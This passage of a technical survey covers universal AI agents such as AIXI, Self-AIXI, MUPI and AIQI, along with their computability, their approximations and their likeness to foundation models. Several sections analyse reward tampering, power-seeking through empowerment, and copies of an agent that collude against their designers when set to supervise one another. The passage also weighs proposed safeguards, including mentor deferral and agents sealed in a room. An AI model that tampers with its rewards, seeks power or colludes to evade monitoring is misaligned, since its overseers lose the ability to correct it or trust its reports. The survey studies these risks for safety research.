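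$$\sum_r P_W(r \mid s,a) \sum_u P_U(u \mid s,r)\, u(s) = \sum_u P_U(u)\, u(s)$$

The right-hand side does not contain the reward, so the agent cannot expect to gain by influencing what it will observe. Designers do not have to list which actions count as tampering, but they must specify how honest rewards depend on utility. A mistake in that specification could teach the agent the wrong goal even without tampering.

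A cruder remedy is to have the agent choose at random among states with high observed reward. Suppose 100 states have an observed and true reward of 0.9, while 10 corrupted states have an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An agent that maximises observed reward chooses a corrupted state and gets a true reward of 0. An agent that picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least 0.9 gets a true reward of 0.82 on average. With only one uncorrupted state instead of 100, that average would drop to 0.08. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* finds that randomisation manages corruption only partially and under some assumptions. Richer data, such as demonstrations of what people want, can sometimes solve the problem completely when the corruption comes from systematic sensor errors.

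A pessimistic agent can ask for help instead. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an AIXI-type agent that always considers it possible that some new event will bring a very low reward, $-L$, at every later step. If the value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. For example, if every plan carries a 0.2% chance of this outcome, other rewards are at most 1 and $L$ is 1,000, no plan is worth more than −1.002 and the mentor takes over. A theorem shows that the agent defers for safety on at most a constant number of steps, so it eventually acts for itself almost all the time. This protects against new ways of tampering only if the mentors are competent and do not introduce such tampering themselves.

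*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) limits an agent's ambitions by sealing it in a room with a human operator and having it maximise only the reward from the current episode, which ends if the operator opens the door. Power over the outside world cannot raise that reward, and the agent eventually learns this. The guarantee does not cover its behaviour before then, and the agent may still try to influence the operator inside the room.

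### From self-prediction to empowerment

Many arguments that advanced agents would seek power start from reward, since resources and survival help an agent to earn more of it. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that universal agents would also seek power for a reason that does not depend on reward. They connect Self-AIXI with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Let $z$ be the agent's next $k$ actions and $h'$ the history that results. Empowerment is the largest mutual information between them that any way of choosing the actions can produce:

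$$\mathcal{I}(h) = \max_p I(z; h' \mid h)$$

An agent that can reach any of four distinguishable rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits. If every action leaves it in the same cell, its empowerment is 0. These values count only what the agent observes, but in Hayashi and Takahashi's notation a history also contains the actions, so $h'$ always reveals $z$. Their definition, taken literally, therefore makes empowerment as high in the cell as in the four rooms.

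Computing mutual information requires the probability $p(z \mid h')$ that particular actions led to an outcome. Since this is usually hard to calculate, researchers replace it with an approximation $q$, which gives a lower estimate called variational empowerment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{q(z \mid h')}{p(z \mid h)}\Big] = I(z;h' \mid h) - \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid h')\,\|\,q(z \mid h')\big)$$

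The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so a better approximation brings the estimate closer to the mutual information.

Hayashi and Takahashi use the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in place of $p(z \mid h')$, and Self-AIXI's self-model $\zeta$ in place of $q$. They also add a term with the same ratio to Self-AIXI's choice rule:

$$\arg\max_a \Big\{ Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)} \Big\}$$

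They argue that as the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence goes to zero, which maximises variational empowerment. They conclude that AIXI also maximises empowerment, and that a universal agent would seek power even when power would not immediately increase its reward.

### Does the formula imply power-seeking?

The derivation shows at most that an estimate of empowerment becomes accurate. Suppose an agent is locked in a cell where its actions have no effect, so the mutual information is 0. If learning reduces the divergence from 0.7 to 0, variational empowerment rises from −0.7 to 0 because the agent now predicts itself perfectly, but it still has no control over anything.

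The added term also doesn't favour states that offer more control. It depends only on the probabilities that the optimal policy and the self-model give to an action, not on how many outcomes the agent can reach. Hayashi and Takahashi suggest that their agent would prefer a region with many options to one with few when both bring the same short-term reward. AIXI already prefers the region with many options if those options lead to more reward later. If they never do, nothing in the formula favours either region.

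Replacing $p(z \mid h')$ with the optimal policy causes a further problem, because $p(z \mid h')$ describes which actions probably led to an outcome, while a policy gives the probability of choosing an action before the outcome is known. The replacement also fixes how the agent chooses, whereas empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing. An optimal agent that always enters the best of four rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits, but the mutual information between its actual actions and the room it enters is 0, because neither ever varies.

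The choice rule also has problems. When $\lambda$ is not zero, it includes a term that the original Self-AIXI lacks. Computing this term requires the optimal policy, which Self-AIXI is meant to approximate. The term also has the wrong sign for positive $\lambda$, so it pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. For example, if the optimal policy takes R with probability 0.9 and the self-model gives R and L equal probability, then with $\lambda = 1$ the term subtracts 0.59 from the value of R and adds 1.61 to the value of L.

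Hayashi and Takahashi describe $\lambda$ as positive in one part of their appendix and negative in another, and a negative value would correct the direction. When the optimal policy is deterministic, the term is finite for the optimal action and infinite for all others, but the appendix also omits it in this case because they treat it as the same for every action.

The convergence claim also needs more than they assume. They cite Self-AIXI's convergence theorem without its off-policy condition, which can fail for Solomonoff priors. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's value approaches the optimum. If two actions are equally good, the self-model may come to predict one with certainty while $\pi^*$ always takes the other, and the divergence then grows without limit.

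Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as primarily conceptual. They argue informally that the agent would seek power, without a theorem about which states it would reach. Their conclusion may still be true of many agents for the older reason that power helps secure reward. Cohen and colleagues' unambitious agent shows that this reason also depends on the design, since an agent can plan well within an episode and have no use for power outside its room.

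### What self-prediction and embeddedness change

The convergence theorems for self-predicting agents are about prediction and reward, but they also have a consequence for safety. Suppose that, under Self-AIXI's beliefs about the world, honest work always has a value of 0.6 and tampering a value of 1. An agent that kept working would always fall 0.4 short of the optimum, which the theorem rules out when its conditions hold. Self-AIXI therefore has the same incentive to tamper as AIXI.

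When the conditions fail, a bad self-model may still keep the agent from tampering. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, while tampering takes five steps of unrewarded preparation and then earns 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the whole tampering plan is worth 0.95. If the self-model predicts that the agent will return to honest work after one step of preparation, Self-AIXI values that step at 0.594 and keeps working for 0.6. Designers could not rely on this restraint, because it would vanish once the self-model predicted that the agent would continue with the plan. The growing planning horizon in MUPI removes it anyway.

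In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Bill Hibbard defines AI systems that learn models of their own calculations of future value, and proposes using this self-prediction to keep them from corrupting the source of their rewards. He had earlier suggested that an agent could avoid wireheading if it had some prior knowledge of its environment and a utility function defined on its internal model of the world. According to *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, he was inspired by the way most people avoid addictive drugs because they foresee that addiction would change their motives in ways they now consider bad.

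Embeddedness adds a risk of collusion when copies of an agent supervise each other. Suppose two copies check each other for tampering, with rewards that match the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where staying silent counts as cooperating and reporting counts as defecting. A MUPI agent that is sufficiently confident it faces a copy stays silent, whereas a causal agent would report the other. The same calculation lets copies cooperate usefully and collude against their designers.

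Problem 7 remains the hardest to express. A commenter on Wyeth's essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* objects that AIXI misses inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal it was trained for, because AIXI is given its goal by definition. Wyeth replies that AIXI still has to learn where its rewards come from. If a harmful hypothesis has too much prior weight, AIXI may keep believing in a deranged source of reward and avoid the exploration that would correct it. To an observer, AIXI could then appear to have acquired a different goal. This is an analogy to inner misalignment, since AIXI would still be maximising expected reward by its own beliefs, and Wyeth says he remains confused about how far the analogy extends.

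Wyeth considers AIXI a useful model for safety because modern AI systems also combine a largely opaque predictor with training on rewards. He is not convinced that embedded agency is the right frame for the remaining problems. He expects results about AIXI to hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all, and thinks constant-factor errors could ruin an attempt to give a system human values. He therefore has more hope for systems that do limited damage while they repeatedly ask people to clarify their goals.

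## Computability, approximation and learned models

No computer can run the universal agents described so far, but programs can approximate some of them better than others. How useful the theory is to engineers depends partly on what such approximations would achieve and on whether today's learned models are among them.

### What a program could do

Suppose a programmer wants to know a number, such as the probability that an agent will take a certain action. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four cases:

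- Computable: a program prints the exact answer and stops.
- Estimable: the programmer names a precision, such as 0.001, and the program stops with an estimate at least that close.
- Lower semicomputable: the program prints rising estimates. Each is a guaranteed minimum, but the true number may be much higher.
- Limit-computable: the estimates converge, but they may rise and fall on the way and give no sign of how close they are.

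A program can approximate the value of each of AIXI's actions in the limit, but this may not be enough to choose one. If two actions both have a value of exactly 0.6, the estimates might be 0.601 and 0.599, and later 0.5999 and 0.6001, so the program may switch between the actions forever. Wyeth and Hutter note that exact AIXI may be as hard as $\Delta^0_3$, the level above problems that a program can solve in the limit. At that level, a program may need an oracle for which ordinary programs halt even to make guesses that converge.

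The program can avoid this difficulty by switching actions only when another action's estimated value is more than 0.01 higher. Because the estimates converge, the switching eventually stops at an action whose value is at most 0.01 below the best. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a near-optimal AIXI of this kind is limit-computable. The same reasoning applies to Joint AIXI, because a program can also approximate Joint AIXI's predictions in the limit.

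Reflective AIXI needs no tolerance, because its oracle breaks ties and some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can follow the agent's procedure using current estimates of the oracle's answers. As these estimates improve, the program's action probabilities converge to the agent's.

| Agent | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| AIXI | Approximate the values of actions, but perhaps never settle on one |
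| Near-optimal AIXI | Settle eventually on an action within a fixed margin of the best |
| Joint AIXI | The same as for AIXI, with or without a margin |
| Reflective AIXI | Act at random, with probabilities that converge to the agent's |
| Embedded AIXI with a reflective oracle | The same as for reflective AIXI |
| Embedded AIXI with a RUI oracle | Carry out the agent's policy if something supplies the oracle's answers |

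The search that approximates a reflective oracle relies on lower bounds, so it does not work directly for the RUI oracle. A RUI query concerns the ratio of two of the mixture's probabilities, and lower bounds on both do not bound their ratio.

### An anytime algorithm with no deadline

A user can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment and still get an answer. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a limit-computable oracle gives reflective AIXI a stochastic anytime algorithm. They consider this a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI, and think it suggests an effective way to approximate AIXI. The advantage is smaller if AIXI is allowed to take near-optimal actions, since that version is also limit-computable. Unlike that version, reflective AIXI can predict other agents like itself.

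"Effective" here means possible in principle. No program can calculate, for every query, how long to wait for a good guess at the oracle's answer, because another program could then use that calculation to contradict the oracle. The known search is also enormous, with about $10^{30}$ possible trial oracles already at level 10, where it covers only ten queries.

Convergence doesn't help an agent with limited time. The theory assumes that the world doesn't change while the agent computes, but a robot in traffic has to decide which calculations are worth doing and when to stop. Reflective AIXI's choice rule doesn't cover either decision. If engineers stopped the algorithm after a million steps, the result would be an ordinary computable policy. Reflective AIXI could learn to predict that policy, which belongs to its class, but the theorems about reflective AIXI would not apply to the policy.

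Researchers have also tried restricting the hypotheses. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) gives less weight to programs that run slowly, which can make a version of AIXI computable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes such versions as still impractical.

Any computable predictor also falls short of a universal mixture, and more training cannot close the gap. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that if a mixture contains every computable deterministic sequence, no computable predictor can keep its expected excess loss against that mixture below a fixed bound at all horizons. On a computable sequence built to defeat it, the predictor loses about a bit or more at every step, while the mixture's total loss stays bounded. The gap may hardly matter in practice. If the mixture gives the sequence a weight of $2^{-20}$, this argument guarantees only that the expected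 gap grows by at least about a millionth of a bit per step.

### The likeness to foundation models

Meulemans and colleagues compare their agents with foundation models, the large networks behind systems such as chatbots. Many of these networks learn to predict the next item in a sequence, which may be an observation or an action. MUPI's mixture over universes also predicts both. Planning a few steps ahead with the mixture resembles MuZero's search with a learned model.

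Training can also produce something close to Bayesian updating. Suppose half of a network's training sequences come from a lever that gives a reward with probability 0.9, and half from one that gives a reward with probability 0.3. After one reward, Bayes' rule gives the levers weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the next reward has probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. A network with the lowest possible average prediction loss on these sequences must also predict 0.75, even if it never calculates the weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the network adapts to the current sequence while its parameters stay fixed.

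Meulemans and colleagues also see a network trained on records of agents predicting each other as a practical counterpart to the RUI. The network predicts without simulating what each agent thinks the other thinks. If its prediction is poor, it may do better by reasoning explicitly through a few levels of mutual prediction. This reasoning adds computation but no evidence, so an ideal RUI would gain nothing from it.

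They concede several differences:

- An embedded Bayesian agent updates exact weights on all its hypotheses. Engineers train a network by gradient descent, which changes its parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Some theoretical work suggests that this can approximate Bayesian inference, but nobody knows how to make it do so reliably from a prior that favours simplicity.
- The agent learns from one unbroken life, whereas a network learns from batches of separate episodes. A network that fits recent data too closely may fail when other agents change.
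- A practical network will probably lack a grain of truth, because the agents' hypotheses are machines with an oracle that no computer can fully implement. Whether the benefits of the theory fade gradually or vanish without a grain of truth is an open question.

The last difference is the most damaging, because the convergence theorems depend on the grain of truth. The likeness also weakens after pretraining, when engineers usually use the trained predictor as a starting point for model-free reinforcement learning, which reinforces actions that worked in the past. Meulemans and colleagues criticise this because it does not use the predictor to anticipate how the future will differ from the past.

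### Sequence models that infer their opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), from the same Google group, tested a small version of the idea in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1.

The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents that reacted only to the previous round. Each simple opponent was defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agents had to work out from the play whom they were facing.

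One of the two training methods, Predictive Policy Improvement, approximates MUPI's embedded agents. A single recurrent network with 128 hidden units predicts actions, observations and rewards. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the return $\hat{Q}$ of each option. It then shifts the network's own prediction $p$ of its action towards the better options:

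$$\pi(a \mid h) = \frac{p(a \mid h)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}(h,a)}}{Z(h)}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of the shift, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The network first learned from 200,000 games between pairs of the simple opponents. Then, in each of 30 phases, the agent played 20,000 new games and a freshly initialised network learned from all the games so far. Self-AIXI improves in a similar loop, by learning to predict its own improved actions.

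The other method, a standard model-free algorithm called A2C, trained a similar network without planning. Agents of both types came to cooperate with other learning agents, on average over ten runs. Both types came to defect instead if, during training, they learned at the start of each game whom they were facing, or if Weis and colleagues removed the simple opponents.

Weis and colleagues explain the results in three steps, which they tested separately:

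1. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify each one during a game and play a good reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing so that the frozen agent did best to cooperate while the new agent took the larger share. The extorting agent earned about 0.9 per round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with A2C.
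3. When two extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With A2C, this cooperation later collapsed in some of the five runs.

The experiment shows that sequence models can learn to predict and influence each other without an oracle, at least in a game with two actions. It does not test MUPI's more distinctive prediction, that an agent may cooperate because its own choice is evidence about a similar agent's choice. The players cooperated because each could influence the other in later rounds, which dualistic agents can also do. A2C agents learned to cooperate this way without predicting their own actions in MUPI's sense. Agents trained only against another learner of the same design ended up defecting, so similarity alone was not enough to produce cooperation. This result is only weak evidence against MUPI's prediction, because the predictive agents in this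 condition had first learned from random play, which gave them no reason to expect similar agents to act alike.

Weis and colleagues also connect their method to the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best response to beliefs that are accurate about actual play. They prove that if training reaches a stable point where every network predicts the games perfectly, the agents' behaviour is consistent with such an equilibrium. At that point $p$ and $\pi$ are equal, so every action the agent sometimes takes must have the same estimated return. For actions it never takes, the proof constructs a belief that they bring the lowest possible reward from then on. The theorem therefore shows that some beliefs would justify the behaviour, but not that the trained network holds them or that training reaches a stable point with perfect predictions.

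### A universal agent without a world model

Many practical learning systems, including A2C, have no model of their environment. Until 2026, every agent with a general optimality proof in this theory used an environment model. *A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, introduces AIQI, which predicts its own returns directly.

For each possible action, AIQI predicts the return, which is the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability it acts at random. A return remains unknown until $H$ more rewards have arrived, so AIQI inserts known returns into its history only at intervals of $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. If both are 12, then at step 100 it learns from the returns that began at steps 88, 76, 64 and so on. The return from step 88 depends on the rewards up to step 99, which have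 all arrived. AIQI uses $N$ predictors in turn, so that one is ready at every step.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimum and stays there, in every environment for which its predictors have a grain of truth. Those predictors must cover returns that depend on AIQI's own future behaviour, which is the same circularity that Self-AIXI faces. A reflective oracle again provides a suitable class, so removing the world model does not make the agent computable. The proof also requires demanding conditions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a margin of 0.1, AIQI must explore at most once in 10,000 steps on average and predict returns over 917 steps to within 1/10,000.

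AIQI has another weakness when it learns from someone else's behaviour. In the two-move game that trapped Self-AIXI, suppose AIQI observes a player who opens with R but plays the rewarding second R only 30% of the time. AIQI then estimates that opening with R is worth 0.3, so it chooses L, which is worth 0.4. AIXI could learn the rules of the game from the same record and would open with R. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even when AIXI would succeed.

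They also compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW, an older approximation of AIXI, on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a 4×4 grid. Each program had eight runs per game. The AIQI program played 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW played 10,000, because planning makes each of its steps much slower. For the same computing time, the AIQI program did better in all three games, though MC-AIXI-CTW can still reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. The AIQI program looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead and used $N = H$, without the extra interval that the proof requires, so its success does little to test the theorem.

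### Are idealisations of this kind useless?

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a forum post that presents part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, argued that taking embeddedness seriously makes theories like AIXI irrelevant. In these theories, the ideal is to search all the strategies an agent could carry out and follow the best, but the agent usually can't carry out that search. Solomonoff induction, for example, averages over computable predictors but is not computable itself. Any averaging that a computer can do is already part of a single strategy the agent could carry out, so the ideal describes only the extra benefit of doing what no real agent can do.

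The commenter also denied that good practical strategies approximate the ideal. A strong chess player often makes the same moves as someone who consults every chess player and weights their advice by past success, without following that rule even roughly.

Others replied that ideals often lead to good methods. For example, searching a chess game to the end is impossible, but searching a few moves ahead and estimating who is winning works well. The commenter answered that a single ideal can have many approximations of very different quality. Ten terms of one series for π give 3.04, while ten terms of another give 3.142. Both series converge to π, so their shared limit cannot explain why one is more accurate after ten terms.

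That answer is convincing about practical success, and the 2026 experiments support it. Weis and colleagues used two methods, only one of them inspired by MUPI, but the other also produced cooperation. They attribute the results to the variety of opponents and the agents' ability to adapt, an explanation that does not need a universal prior.

The objection is less convincing against reflective agents. It assumes that $R$ lies outside $S$, but with a reflective oracle, the best response to a mixture over $S$ is itself in $S$. This shows that agents can consistently reason about others who reason in the same way, which no list of practical strategies could establish. However, $S$ then includes strategies that no computer can carry out. Keeping $R$ inside a realistic $S$ would fully answer the objection, but none of these constructions does so.

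Impossibility results are the best defence of the idealisations, because they do not depend on approximating anything. In the counterexample to Self-AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power knows its environment almost perfectly but never corrects a false belief about itself. Faster computers alone would not fix this, and an engineer can use that fact without building an approximation of Self-AIXI.
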